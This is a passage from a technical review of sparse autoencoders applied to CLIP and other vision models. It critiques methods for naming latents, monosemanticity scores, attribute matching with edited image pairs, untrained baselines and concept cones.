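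The last step trains a linear classifier on the latents. If z(x) is the sparse code of picture x and Ω the matrix of class weights, the classifier and its loss are

$$t(x)=\Omega\,z(x),\qquad \mathcal{L}=\text{CE}\big(t(x),y\big)+\lambda_2\|\Omega\|_1,$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, and y is the correct class. The second term favours classifiers that use few latents. The SAE and its names stay the same for every dataset, so only Ω needs new training.

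### Accuracy without meaning

The table gives accuracy in per cent with CLIP ViT-B/16. The four earlier bottleneck models use concepts chosen for each dataset. The linear probe works directly on CLIP's embeddings.

| Model | ImageNet | Places365 (scenes) | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 80.2 | 55.1 | 96.2 | 83.1 |
| LF-CBM | 75.4 | 50.6 | 94.6 | 77.4 |
| LaBo | 78.9 | – | 95.7 | 81.2 |
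| CDM | 79.3 | 52.6 | 95.3 | 80.5 |
| DCLIP | 68.0 | 40.3 | – | – |
| Discover-then-Name | 79.5 | 55.1 | 96.0 | 82.1 |

Discover-then-Name beats every earlier bottleneck model here, though only by 0.2 points on ImageNet. With each of the other two versions of CLIP, ResNet-50 and ViT-L/14, it leads on two of the four datasets. Matching models whose concepts were picked for the task is a good result for a dictionary trained only on CC3M. The claim that the dictionary is independent of the task is weaker for ImageNet, because Rao and colleagues chose the settings of their ResNet-50 SAE by the zero-shot accuracy of its reconstructions on ImageNet. They ended up with the weakest of the five sparsity penalties they tried.

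These accuracies reveal very little about the names. Suppose a linear probe scores a class by the dot product u·x. If the SAE reconstructs x as the sum of $z_cp_c$, then

$$u\cdot x\;\approx\;\sum_c z_c\,(u\cdot p_c),$$

up to a constant for the SAE's offset, if it has one. A classifier that gives latent c the weight $u\cdot p_c$ will reproduce the probe's decisions, whatever the atoms stand for. Good reconstruction is enough to explain why the bottleneck comes so close to the linear probe, and on Places365 even equals it. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) makes the same objection to bottleneck models in general: once the concept layer is wide enough, even random features let a linear classifier approximate the original predictions.

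The objection is weaker when the classifier may use only a handful of latents. Rao and colleagues report that, with a small loss of accuracy, very few latents can supply 90% of the class score. They restricted the classifier most on a version of Waterbirds whose training pictures always pair landbirds with land and waterbirds with water, allowing it five latents for each class. The landbird latents were named "sparrow", "parrot", "crow", "forest" and "clic", and the waterbird latents were named "gull", "ducks", "landing", "beach" and "canoeing". They sorted the ten latents into birds and non-birds by name alone, then removed one group or the other.

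| Test pictures | All ten latents | Bird latents only | Non-bird latents only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 98.6 | 96.8 | 95.0 |
| Waterbirds on water | 93.3 | 91.4 | 85.8 |
| Landbirds on water | 71.3 | 86.6 | 28.5 |
| Waterbirds on land | 57.5 | 71.3 | 28.8 |

Without the bird latents, accuracy on the unfamiliar combinations falls far below the 50% expected from guessing, as it should if the remaining latents respond to the background. The test could have proved the names wrong, but the latents behaved as their names implied. This is the best evidence in the paper that the names mean something, though it only supports them at a coarse level. A latent that responds to every small brown bird would pass as "sparrow", and "clic" passed as a non-bird although nobody could say what it refers to.

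### Rating the names

For a more direct check, Rao and colleagues asked people to judge 15 latents and their names. They ranked all 8,192 latents by the cosine similarity between atom and name, then randomly drew five from the top 2,000, five from the middle 4,192 and five from the bottom 2,000. For comparison, they added nine individual coordinates of the CLIP embedding, named by CLIP-Dissect, an earlier tool for labelling the units of a network. For each latent or coordinate, participants saw the twelve pictures that activated it most strongly, four from each of three datasets. They rated on a five-point scale whether the pictures shared a recognisable concept and whether the name described it.

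The SAE's latents got clearly higher ratings than the raw coordinates on both questions. Latents with lower cosine similarity also got lower ratings, so the similarity is some indication of quality. The lowest group, which represents a quarter of the dictionary, did poorly, and Rao and colleagues conclude that some latents correspond to no concept that people can interpret. The survey covered only five latents from each group, circulated internally and got 22 responses, so we can't use it to estimate what share of the names is good.

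Their other test used SUNAttributes, a set of scene photographs with human labels for 102 attributes. They used these attributes as the vocabulary and compared the ones the latents indicated with the human labels. The measure was the Jaccard index, the number of attributes on both lists divided by the number on either. The latents scored 18.3%, which means that about three in ten attributes on each list also appear on the other, if the lists are equally long. This was better than the 15.7% reported for CDM in a similar set-up, but comparing CLIP's embeddings directly with the attribute words scored 22.0%, so the SAE did not help when the attributes could be listed in advance.

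### When the right word is missing

Two latents in the SAE were named "bridges", but one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When Rao and colleagues added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the vocabulary, the latents received those names. When they removed "bridges" instead, the names changed to "prague" and "lisbon", cities known for an arch bridge and a suspension bridge respectively. Removing "tree" likewise changed the names of two "tree" latents to "ornaments" and "branches".

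Rao and colleagues present this as a way to control how specific the names are. It also shows that the rule assigns another word when the right one is absent, and a user cannot tell when this has happened. Someone who read "lisbon" in the code of a picture of San Francisco would conclude that CLIP had confused the two cities, although the latent had correctly responded to a suspension bridge. The cosine similarity would presumably be lower for "lisbon" than for "suspension bridge", but Discover-then-Name keeps the closest word however low its similarity. It uses a cut-off only in the SUNAttributes test.

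Even a latent with a clear pattern can have a misleading name. A latent named "bros" responded to two creatures side by side, whether people, dogs, rats or cats, and one named "column" responded to long, narrow things, including a rocket and an animal's head. The names make sense alongside the pictures but would be hard to interpret without them.

A related weakness is that Rao and colleagues judge their examples by a standard that few names could fail. They accept a name if the thing is visible, if something in the picture looks like it, or if people associate it with the scene. For example, they accept "toaster" for a junkyard because of the corroded surfaces, "jaw" for a jug because of its opening, and "infantry" for a trench. They do count some names as errors, such as "districts" for a football field and "truth" for a memorial plaque. They also found "plane" among the main reasons the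 model mistook an indoor bus station for an airport terminal. No plane was visible, and they suspect that CLIP or the SAE had learned to associate planes with such halls.

### Nested thresholds

In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (ICML 2025), Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek borrowed this naming rule but added tests that a name must pass. Their main contribution is a different SAE, designed to avoid the drawbacks of the two usual ways of enforcing sparsity.

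The ReLU SAE penalises the sum of the weights, which makes them too small. Consider a single latent whose atom has length 1, and an embedding that contains the amount a of it. Training minimises

$$(a-z)^2+\lambda z,$$

and the minimum lies at z = a − λ/2. Every weight comes out λ/2 too low, and a concept weaker than λ/2 disappears. A TopK SAE has no such shrinkage, but it allows the same number of latents for every picture.

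The Matryoshka SAE (MSAE) applies TopK several times to the same activations. The most selective level keeps the 64 largest, later levels keep more, and the last allows all 6,144. The decoder reconstructs the embedding at each level, and the loss adds up the errors:

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{h}\alpha_i\,\|x-\hat{x}_i\|_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_i$ is the reconstruction from the $k_i$ largest activations. The weights $\alpha_i$ are either all equal or fall step by step from 7 to 1, which gives the most weight to the shortest code. Zaigrajew and colleagues use the second version, "reverse weighting", in their applications. After training, they drop the thresholds and let every latent with a positive activation contribute.

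The MSAE nests the latents selected for each picture, since the 64 strongest are always among the 128 strongest. Other Matryoshka SAEs instead set aside a fixed group of general latents. Zaigrajew and colleagues expect the short codes to capture coarse concepts and the longer ones to add detail. To test for a hierarchy, they reconstructed ImageNet embeddings from increasing numbers of latents, starting with the strongest. The MSAE kept improving, while SAEs trained with k = 32 or 64 stopped improving soon after reaching that many latents. The experiment shows that reconstruction improves gradually, but it doesn't test whether the strongest latents stand for "dog" and the weaker ones for "poodle".

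### A thousand active latents

The abstract reports a cosine similarity of 0.99, less than 0.1 of the variance unexplained and a sparsity of about 80%. Sparsity here means the share of latents that are zero, so about 1,230 of the 6,144 latents are active for each picture. The table gives more exact figures for ImageNet with CLIP ViT-L/14, with the shares converted into counts. The last column shows how many latents passed all the naming tests described below.

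| SAE with 6,144 latents | Zeros | Active latents (approx.) | Cosine similarity | Unexplained variance | Validated names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, λ = 0.03 | 92.0% | 490 | 0.928 | 0.185 | 97 |
| ReLU, λ = 0.003 | 64.9% | 2,160 | 0.998 | 0.004 | 29 |
| TopK, k = 64 | 95.0% | 310 | 0.912 | 0.172 | 238 |
| TopK, k = 256 | 90.0% | 610 | 0.994 | 0.011 | 134 |
| MSAE, reverse weighting | 82.9% | 1,050 | 0.997 | 0.007 | 140 |
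| MSAE, equal weighting | 74.8% | 1,550 | 0.999 | 0.002 | 125 |

SpLiCE describes most pictures with 5 to 20 words, which a person can read at a glance. A code with 1,050 entries is at least 50 times as long, and longer than the 768-entry embedding it is supposed to explain.

A meaningless dictionary can do better on these two measures. In one example, 768 latents represent the coordinate axes of the embedding space, another 768 represent the opposite directions, and the other 4,608 are always zero. For each coordinate, one latent of the pair takes the positive values and the other the negative ones. The reconstruction is perfect and uses 768 latents, so 87.5% of the code is zero. Counting the latents that never activate would distinguish this dictionary from the MSAE, which has almost none, but sparsity and reconstruction alone don't distinguish a useful dictionary from the original, unreadable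 coordinates.

Enlarging the dictionary also raises both the percentage of zeros and the number of active latents. With reverse weighting, the share of zeros rises from 82.9% to 88.4% and then 92.7% as the dictionary grows from 6,144 latents to 12,288 and then 24,576. Zaigrajew and colleagues regard this as an improvement in sparsity, but the number of active latents grows from about 1,050 to 1,430 and then 1,790.

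The comparison with TopK also needs some care. An SAE that keeps the 64 largest activations can't have 310 active latents, so the measurement apparently left out the threshold used in training. With that threshold, 99% of the SAE's code would be zero.

The MSAE reconstructs embeddings well without a fixed limit on the number of activations, and it handles captions, which it had not seen in training, better than the TopK SAEs do. On CC3M's captions its cosine similarity was 0.971, against 0.585 to 0.742 for the TopK SAEs and 0.981 for a ReLU SAE. A reader could also ignore most of a long code, since Zaigrajew and colleagues suggest, following earlier work on language models, that weak activations help reconstruction but carry little meaning. But if only the few strongest activations matter, the MSAE should be compared with other SAEs on short codes, where an SAE trained with k = 32 reconstructs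 slightly better.

### 140 names for 6,144 latents

Zaigrajew and colleagues recognise that the nearest-word rule assigns a name even when no good match exists. They also point out that a general word such as "mammal" may be close to both a cat latent and a dog latent. They took the most frequent single words from LAION's captions, the source of SpLiCE's vocabulary, and required each match to pass three tests:

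- The cosine similarity between atom and word must exceed 0.42.
- The best match must be more than twice as strong as the second best.
- A latent may have only one word, the one closest to it.

They then checked the top words of the surviving latents by hand. For the MSAE with reverse weighting, 1,136 matches exceeded 0.42. Allowing only one word per latent left 237, and the ratio test left 140. These 140 are the source of the "over 120" concepts in the abstract and make up 2.3% of the 6,144 latents. In the largest dictionary, 121 of 24,576 latents passed, or 0.5%.

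The threshold of 0.42 is well above chance. By a rough calculation, an atom pointing in a random direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.14 with the closest of 10,000 words, if the words are spread evenly over 768 dimensions. But the threshold applies only to this set-up, because the scores also depend on whether the SAE's offset is subtracted from the words. An SAE subtracts this learned offset from each embedding before encoding it. When Zaigrajew and colleagues subtracted it from the words as well, matches that had scored around 0.5 fell to around 0.2. They chose not to subtract it from the words because the higher scores agreed better with their own inspection.

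The ratio test is more doubtful. The paper mostly describes it as comparing a latent's best word with its second-best word. A latent that responded perfectly to blue things would then fail, because the vocabulary contains "blue", "blau" and "bleu". In one example, however, the paper compares the two latents that best fit the word "6", which would penalise a dictionary for having two latents for similar concepts. Good latents can fail either version, so Zaigrajew and colleagues decline to conclude that the other 98% are meaningless.

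Naming can fail when a latent responds to a real pattern that no single word describes. One latent in a larger dictionary had "hl", "hri" and "hig" as its closest words, with similarities of 0.45, 0.44 and 0.43. It passes the first test, and Discover-then-Name would have called it "hl". But the captions that activated it most strongly contained "hawk", "habitat", "holiday" and "harbour", so it seems to respond to words that begin with h.

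Passing doesn't guarantee a good name. The latent named "alcoholic" responded to captions about beer, bars and empty bottles. The word is fine as a description of drinks, but if it appeared in the code of a portrait, a reader would take it as a claim about the person.

The counts in the table also cast doubt on the link between reconstruction and meaning. The TopK SAE with k = 64 has the lowest cosine similarity of the six SAEs but the most validated names, 238. Among the ReLU SAEs, the number of names falls as reconstruction improves. Zaigrajew and colleagues take this as evidence that sparsity makes latents specialise. The MSAE balances sparsity and reconstruction better, but it did not produce more nameable latents.

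The validated latents also do not account for most of the strongest activations. In ImageNet's validation set, 21 images activated an MSAE latent with a strength above 15, and the latent had passed the tests in only eight of these cases.

### Turning up "germany"

Once a latent has been validated, it can be adjusted to change search results. Zaigrajew and colleagues searched ImageNet for the pictures most similar to one of an Irish police vehicle. They then increased the weight of the latent "germany" from 0.3 to 20 and to 30, converted the code back into a CLIP embedding and searched again. The original picture remained the closest match, but a German police vehicle now ranked second.

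After scaling, the embeddings have an average length of √768, or about 27.7, while each atom has length 1. An edit that gives the "germany" atom a weight of 30 is therefore longer than the typical embedding it modifies.

The example suggests that the atom points towards Germany, at least for police cars, but it doesn't establish that the SAE was needed. The latent got its name because its atom lies close to CLIP's text embedding of "germany", so adding that text embedding to the picture's embedding might have had much the same effect. Zaigrajew and colleagues don't report this comparison, and they show the search for only one picture.

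### Gender in CelebA

The second application is searching for biases in a classifier built on CLIP. Zaigrajew and colleagues trained a single-layer classifier to predict gender from the embeddings of CelebA's faces. It was almost always right, with an F1 score of about 0.99. They then examined six latents: "bearded", "blondes", "black", "hair", "glasses" and "ginger". "Bearded" was stronger in pictures that the classifier labelled male and "blondes" in those it labelled female, while "glasses" was moderately associated with the male label.

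Since the classifier's labels almost always agree with the true ones, these differences mostly describe who has a beard or wears glasses in CelebA. A classifier that ignored glasses would show the same differences. To test whether the classifier relies on the latents, Zaigrajew and colleagues raised the latents' weights for one woman and one man and recorded the predicted gender. The predictions moved in the expected directions and then levelled off, and the researchers interpreted the levels as a measure of each association's strength.

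For a single-layer classifier, the effect follows from a short calculation. If u is the classifier's weight vector, adding s times the atom p to an embedding changes the log-odds of "female" by

$$s\,(u\cdot p),$$

apart from any rescaling of the edited embedding. The number u·p is the same for every picture, so there is no need to choose examples. The predicted probability can't go above 1 or below 0, so it must level off for any atom with u·p ≠ 0 if s becomes large enough. The product u·p would be a simpler measure of the association.

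How to interpret that number depends on how well the name describes the atom. Nearly everyone with a beard in CelebA is presumably a man, so the SAE could reconstruct the faces well with a single atom that represents both beards and other male facial features. Raising "bearded" would then make the embedding more male in general, and the classifier's output would change even if it didn't use beards. The same could apply to "glasses" if men who wear them in CelebA tend to be older. Zaigrajew and colleagues checked that the pictures with the strongest activations do show beards, blonde hair and glasses. This supports the names but doesn't rule out that the atoms also represent something else.

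### Names from activations

The nearest-word rule names a latent from its atom, which determines what the latent adds to the reconstruction. But a person reading a code wants to know which pictures activate the latent, and that depends on the encoder's weights, which can differ from the atom. Other naming methods start from the activations. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) runs a vocabulary of 98,619 words through the model, names each feature after the words that activate it most, and compares those words with the feature's top pictures. The two usually agree, though the connection isn't always obvious. For example, one feature responds to pictures of British currency, buildings and food, while its top words are mostly names of cities. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) has a multimodal language model summarise the pictures with the highest scores.

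The pictures that activate a latent most strongly show what it responds to, but not the limits of that response. If they all show ripe tomatoes, the latent might stand for tomatoes, red things or round things. According to *AnyBottle* (2026), naming by CLIP similarity in a single pass tends to miss such boundaries and counterexamples. Newer methods generate or edit pictures to test these boundaries, for instance by changing the colour and keeping the shape. This is impractical for thousands of latents, so *AnyBottle* first selects the few dozen that a task needs and recommends that a person check the proposed names. That person may also notice when a classifier relies on a correctly named concept for the wrong reason, which no naming method can fix.

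## Checking latents against human annotations

In SpLiCE's user study and in the survey for Discover-then-Name, people looked at a few examples and judged whether the words fitted. Nobody can do this for thousands of latents in dozens of SAEs. One substitute is to measure how similar the pictures that activate a latent are to each other. Another is to compare each latent with existing human labels for the pictures, which tests more directly whether latents match concepts. But random directions can score surprisingly well on some versions of both tests, so the interpretation of a score depends heavily on the baseline.

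### How similar are a latent's pictures?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), Pach, Karthik and colleagues propose a monosemanticity score for individual latents. A latent is monosemantic if it responds to only one thing, and the score assumes that the pictures activating such a latent look alike. A second model, usually DINOv2 (a vision model trained without text), embeds a large set of pictures, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity of pictures n and m. The latent's activations are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which gives $\tilde a_n$ for picture n. The score is the average similarity over all pairs, weighted by how strongly both pictures activate the latent:

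$$\text{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m}$$

Suppose a latent has activations of 1 and 0.8 on two pictures of koalas and 0.1 on a picture of a bus. The koalas have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.05 to the bus. The three pairs have the weights 0.8, 0.1 and 0.08, so the score is (0.72 + 0.005 + 0.004) / 0.98 = 0.74.

(The formula in the paper divides by the number of pairs, not by the sum of the weights. A latent active on 100 of 50,000 pictures could then score at most 0.000004, which doesn't fit the reported values. The paper also describes the score in words as a weighted average.)

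Pach and colleagues trained SAEs on CLIP ViT-L/14 embeddings of ImageNet pictures, with about 20 active latents per picture. The table shows the scores for CLIP's final embedding, which has 768 entries.

| Latents | BatchTopK, average | BatchTopK, best | Matryoshka, average | Matryoshka, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| 3,072 | 0.19 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| 12,288 | 0.16 | 0.85 | 0.19 | 0.91 |
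| 49,152 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Raw coordinates | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The paper's main comparison uses the best latent of each SAE, but the average latent scores much lower. Latents that score 0.9 respond to close-ups of koalas or to hockey, while an average of 0.2 means that most latents respond to pictures that are quite different from one another. Rarely active latents may partly explain the perfect scores in the largest dictionaries, because a latent that is active on only two nearly identical pictures scores close to 1. If the two pictures are unrelated, the score can be below zero, and the lowest scores do fall as the dictionary grows, from 0.01 to −0.12 for the Matryoshka SAE.

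Sparser codes score better but reconstruct worse. With one active latent per picture, the average score was 0.37 and the SAE explained 31% of the variance in the embeddings. With 50, the average fell to 0.07 and the explained variance rose to 75%.

The raw coordinates are a weaker baseline than they seem. Each has a non-zero value for almost every picture, and after rescaling, most values presumably lie near the middle of the range. All pairs of pictures then get similar weights, so the score is close to the average similarity of two random pictures, whatever the coordinate responds to. This would explain why the raw coordinates score 0.0135 with a standard deviation of only 0.0002. A fairer baseline would be as sparse as the SAE, such as the raw coordinates with all values below a high threshold set to zero, or an untrained SAE.

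### Agreement with people

To compare the score with human judgement, Pach and colleagues recruited 71 people on Mechanical Turk, a platform for small paid tasks. Each of 1,000 questions showed the 16 pictures that most strongly activated one latent next to the 16 for another. Three people chose the set that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing", and the majority decided. (Some of the sets came from raw CLIP coordinates.)

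People agreed with the score in 79% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When the two scores differed by less than 0.1, agreement was 56%. When they differed by 0.8 to 0.9, agreement was 93.5% according to the text and 100% according to the appendix.

The study was designed to include about as many pairs with large differences as with small ones. Two latents picked at random from one of these SAEs would typically differ by about 0.2, and people agreed with the score on about 70% of pairs with that difference. The score is therefore good at telling a very uniform set from a very mixed one, but less reliable for the most common comparisons.

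People judged whether the pictures look alike, which is also what the score measures. A latent for "red" that responded to cars, apples and barns would score low, although anyone could name the concept. A latent that responded to five koala pictures but not to 500 other koala pictures would score high, because the score doesn't count the pictures a latent misses.

Pach and colleagues did use human categories in one experiment. They trained a Matryoshka SAE on iNaturalist pictures, which come with a biological classification of the species. They set the sizes of its five groups of latents to the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in the data. For each latent, they calculated how far down the classification its top 16 pictures still belonged together, on a scale from 1 (kingdom) to 5 (family).

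The groups averaged 3.3, 2.9, 3.9, 3.9 and 4.1. Later groups were generally more specific, as Pach and colleagues expected, but the latents meant to cover whole kingdoms responded to pictures from roughly a single class. The SAE had learned a mild ordering from general to specific rather than the biological hierarchy.

### Matching latents to attributes

Klotz and colleagues test latents directly against labels. Their first dataset, CUB, contains bird photographs annotated with 312 attributes, such as "striped breast" or "orange upperparts". For the second, COCO, they use the labels for 80 kinds of object as the concepts. They count a latent as on when its activation is above zero, and compare the images that turn it on with the images that carry a given label.

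Precision is the share of the latent's pictures that have the label, and recall is the share of labelled pictures that switch the latent on. The F1 score combines precision P and recall R:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

One-to-one matching assigns each attribute the latent with the highest F1. This is too strict if the SAE has spread the attribute over several latents, so Klotz and colleagues also match attributes to small groups. A group counts as on if at least one of its latents is on. (One formula in the paper combines them with "and", but the algorithm uses "or".)

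The algorithm builds the group step by step. It selects the latent that best matches the labelled pictures, removes the pictures this latent covers, and looks for the latent that best matches the rest. It stops when another latent would no longer raise the group's F1 or when the group has reached a maximum size, normally three. To select latents, it can use $F_{0.5}$, a version of F1 that gives more importance to precision:

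$$F_{0.5}=\frac{1.25\,PR}{0.25\,P+R}$$

A made-up example shows why precision matters more at this stage. Suppose ten pictures show a striped belly and three latents respond as follows, with A and B responding to different striped pictures.

| Latent | Striped pictures | Other pictures | Precision | Recall | F1 | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
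| C | 9 | 9 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

One-to-one matching picks C, although half of its pictures are wrong. With $F_{0.5}$, the algorithm starts with A and then adds B, which covers five of the six remaining pictures. A and B together find nine of the ten striped bellies with one error, for an F1 of 0.90. Adding C would find the tenth but add at least eight more errors, so the algorithm stops.

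The matching score is the average F1 over all attributes. Because the same labels are used to choose the latents and to score them, a larger dictionary has more chances to match an attribute by chance. Klotz and colleagues found that even an untrained SAE scores higher the more latents it has, so they subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size before comparing dictionaries.

### Pictures that differ in one thing

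A latent can match a label without responding to the thing the label names. In one SAE trained on COCO, the four images that most strongly activated the latent matched to "sports ball" all showed tennis, and one had no visible ball. Balls and tennis occur together so often that labels alone may not separate them. Finding out which one the latent responds to requires removing the ball from the images while leaving the rest of the tennis scene.

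Klotz and colleagues built two sets of picture pairs for this purpose with FLUX.2, an image-editing model. For synCUB, they gave the model a photograph of a bird and a second picture showing the desired attribute, and the model changed only that attribute, for instance from a solid breast to a spotted one. For synCOCO, they used the model to remove one kind of object from a scene. They didn't add objects, because a car inserted in place of a table, for example, would look implausible.

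Editing often failed. Of 9,000 generated COCO pairs, 2,534 remained, all checked by people. People rejected 36% of the pairs that had passed an automatic check, mostly because part of the object was left.

For synCUB, 2,933 of 3,063 pairs remained, but people reviewed only those the automatic check had flagged. In a later blind review of a sample, they rejected about 11% of the unflagged pairs, so perhaps one in ten of these edits is faulty.

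The perturbation score, which Klotz and colleagues call TAPAScore, measures whether the matched latents respond to the edit. For each pair, let $\delta_{\text{add}}$ be the state of the group matched to the added attribute after the edit, minus its state before, with on as 1 and off as 0. Let $\delta_{\text{rem}}$ be the same difference for the removed attribute. Averaged over all pairs, these become $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$, and

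$$\text{perturbation score}=\Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{rem}} .$$

Suppose an edit turns a solid belly into a striped one. Latents 12 and 40 form the group for "striped belly", and latents 7 and 19 form the group for "solid belly". Before the edit, 7 and 19 are on. After it, 40 is on and 7 is off, but 19 is still on. The striped group has changed from off to on, so $\delta_{\text{add}}=1$. Latent 19 keeps the solid group on, so $\delta_{\text{rem}}=0$. The pair contributes 1 − 0 = 1, while a perfect response would contribute 2. On synCOCO, where edits only remove things, the maximum is 1.

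The example also shows two limits of the score. If one latent in a group stays active after a removal, the score doesn't reflect how the rest of the group responded. The score would also have counted latent 19 as unchanged if it had fallen from a strong activation to a barely positive one. Klotz and colleagues ignore strength on purpose because they consider a latent badly disentangled if it encodes different concepts at different strengths.

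They also tried matching latents by activation strength, which gave a lower perturbation score at almost every dictionary size. This is weak support for their choice to match by whether latents are on or off, because the perturbation score also ignores activation strength.

A group might also respond to any edit at all, so Klotz and colleagues counted how often the groups for untouched attributes switched on or off. On average, this happened in 12% of cases on synCOCO and 21% on synCUB. They call this drift low, but on synCUB it affected about one unrelated group in five.

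### Results for birds and everyday scenes

Klotz and colleagues trained TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs on both CLIP ViT-L/14 and a small version of DINOv2, with between 128 and 4,096 latents. All but the JumpReLU SAEs used about 32 active latents per picture, roughly the number of attributes in a CUB picture.

Groups matched the labels better than single latents for every kind of SAE. The gain depended on how the latents were chosen, not just on group size. For a Matryoshka SAE with 256 latents on COCO, joining the ten latents with the best individual F1 scores gave a matching score of 0.08 after subtracting the untrained baseline. The step-by-step algorithm, also allowed ten latents, reached 0.34. With 2,048 latents, the scores were 0.16 and 0.40. When the algorithm could use up to 20 latents on CUB, half of the attributes needed five or fewer.

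To set an upper limit, Klotz and colleagues trained a linear probe with labels for each attribute. On CUB, every SAE scored well below the probes. CLIP's embeddings therefore contain information about these attributes that can be read out along a single direction, but no small group of latents captures it as well. The probe has an advantage because it is trained on the same labels it is tested on, whereas the SAE has never seen them.

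Some groups matched an attribute only in part. One group matched to "orange upperparts" responded to birds with orange underparts, so it had captured the colour but not its place on the body. For "purple underparts", a rare attribute, none of the top four pictures was correct. Other errors are in the labels themselves. One picture of a bird with a clearly striped breast was missing that label, so a latent that responded to it correctly would lose points.

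Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded less well to edits. For TopK SAEs on CUB, the matching score rose up to 2,048 latents, while the perturbation score peaked early and fell sharply. On COCO, the matching score rose and levelled off at around 512 to 1,024 latents. The perturbation score rose over the same range, then fell for BatchTopK and TopK, but for JumpReLU it fell only at 4,096. The exception was the Matryoshka SAE, which responded best to the COCO edits at 2,048 latents but scored lower overall than the other types. With DINOv2, the declines at large sizes were smaller.

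Klotz and colleagues also compared the two scores across all combinations of SAE type and size. On the bird pictures, SAEs with higher matching scores tended to have higher perturbation scores. On synCOCO, the correlation was near zero for groups and negative for single latents, so a good match with COCO's labels doesn't predict that a latent will switch off when its object disappears.

As the tennis latent suggests, this may happen because a large dictionary has room for latents that respond to typical settings, such as a tennis court or a kitchen, and these can match object labels quite precisely. When an edit removes the ball, the court is still there and the latent stays active. Bird photographs have less of this problem because the attributes belong to the bird itself. This explanation is a guess, and the edited pictures might also be unusual enough to disturb a large SAE more than a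 small one.

It is unclear how well these results carry over to other SAEs. The SAEs were trained on pictures from the benchmarks themselves, and CUB's training set has only about 6,000. On CUB, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed test pictures less accurately as the dictionary grew, which Klotz and colleagues interpret as overfitting. The SAEs with 128 to 512 latents weren't overcomplete for CLIP ViT-L/14, whose embeddings have at least 768 entries. An SAE trained on millions of varied pictures might benefit more from having 4,096 latents.

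### SAEs that nobody trained

A trained SAE should at least score better than an untrained one on any measure of interpretability. But SAEs with nearly random directions had already done well on several common evaluations. Klotz and colleagues compared their trained SAEs with random activations unrelated to the images, and with a TopK SAE whose weights were still random.

The matching score dropped clearly in both cases, and the perturbation score fell almost to zero. The monosemanticity score, averaged over all latents, hardly changed on either dataset. FMS, another monosemanticity measure, failed on CUB but not on COCO. It uses a predictor trained to relate latents to attributes. The untrained SAE scored better than the trained ones on CKNNA, which measures whether the codes preserve the neighbourhoods of the original embeddings.

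Each latent in the untrained SAE responds to the pictures that lie furthest along a random direction. Pictures that are close together in CLIP's space tend to look alike, so even a random latent collects somewhat similar pictures.

Purely random activations also scored about as well as a trained SAE, which is harder to explain. In the ImageNet experiments, the average latent scored between 0.12 and 0.23, far above the 0.01 for a random pair of pictures. The datasets may explain the difference. Every picture in CUB shows a bird, so random pairs are already similar. COCO scenes contain many objects, so two pictures with umbrellas may have little else in common, and a perfect umbrella latent would get a low score.

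One defence of the monosemanticity score is that it was made for single latents, not whole dictionaries. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the average only as a proxy. The defence holds for someone who wants to find the most uniform latents in an SAE, which is also the use the human study supports.

But Pach and colleagues suggest averaging the scores over a layer to assess the quality of what an SAE has learned, and they compare SAE types and sizes by their scores. The failed check matters for these uses because their raw-coordinate baseline can't separate the improvement due to training from that due to sparsity alone.

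### Concept cones

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, by Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, compares the atoms themselves with directions that a concept bottleneck model learns from labels, one for each named concept. For CUB, the concepts are 168 of the human-annotated attributes. For ImageNet, they are 3,545 concepts that a vision-language model, rather than a person, assigned to the images. The networks were ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and DINOv2, so none of the results concern CLIP directly.

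The cone of a dictionary is the set of all non-negative weighted sums of its atoms. The dictionary contains a concept if the concept's direction v lies in this cone. No single atom needs to point along v, since two atoms on either side of v can add up to it. Rocchi and colleagues expect a good SAE to contain the bottleneck model's concepts and to need only a few atoms for each.

To measure this, they rebuild each concept direction $v_i$ from the dictionary D by solving the same kind of lasso problem as SpLiCE. This gives non-negative weights $\alpha_i$, from which they calculate how much of the directions' squared length they recover:

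$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\sum_i\|\alpha_i^{\top}D\|_2^2}{\sum_i\|v_i\|_2^2}$$

Coverage near 1 means the atoms can build almost all of the concept directions. Two further measures compare activations. $R^2$ measures how well a linear map predicts the bottleneck model's concept scores from the SAE's codes. The top-20 F1 compares the 20 strongest entries of both models for each picture, after each latent is matched to the concept whose activations correlate with it most.

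The table compares a trained TopK SAE with a random one, with the trained value first in each cell.

| Network and data | Coverage | R² | Top-20 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CUB | 0.25 / 0.65 | 0.96 / 0.85 | 0.09 / 0.06 |
| ViT-B/16, CUB | 0.20 / 0.75 | 0.81 / 0.71 | 0.13 / 0.07 |
| DINOv2, CUB | 0.14 / 0.74 | 0.86 / 0.77 | 0.12 / 0.09 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.17 / 0.87 | 0.71 / 0.32 | 0.14 / 0.04 |
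| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.01 / 0.91 | 0.76 / 0.20 | 0.17 / 0.05 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | 0.01 / 0.87 | 0.77 / 0.27 | 0.15 / 0.05 |

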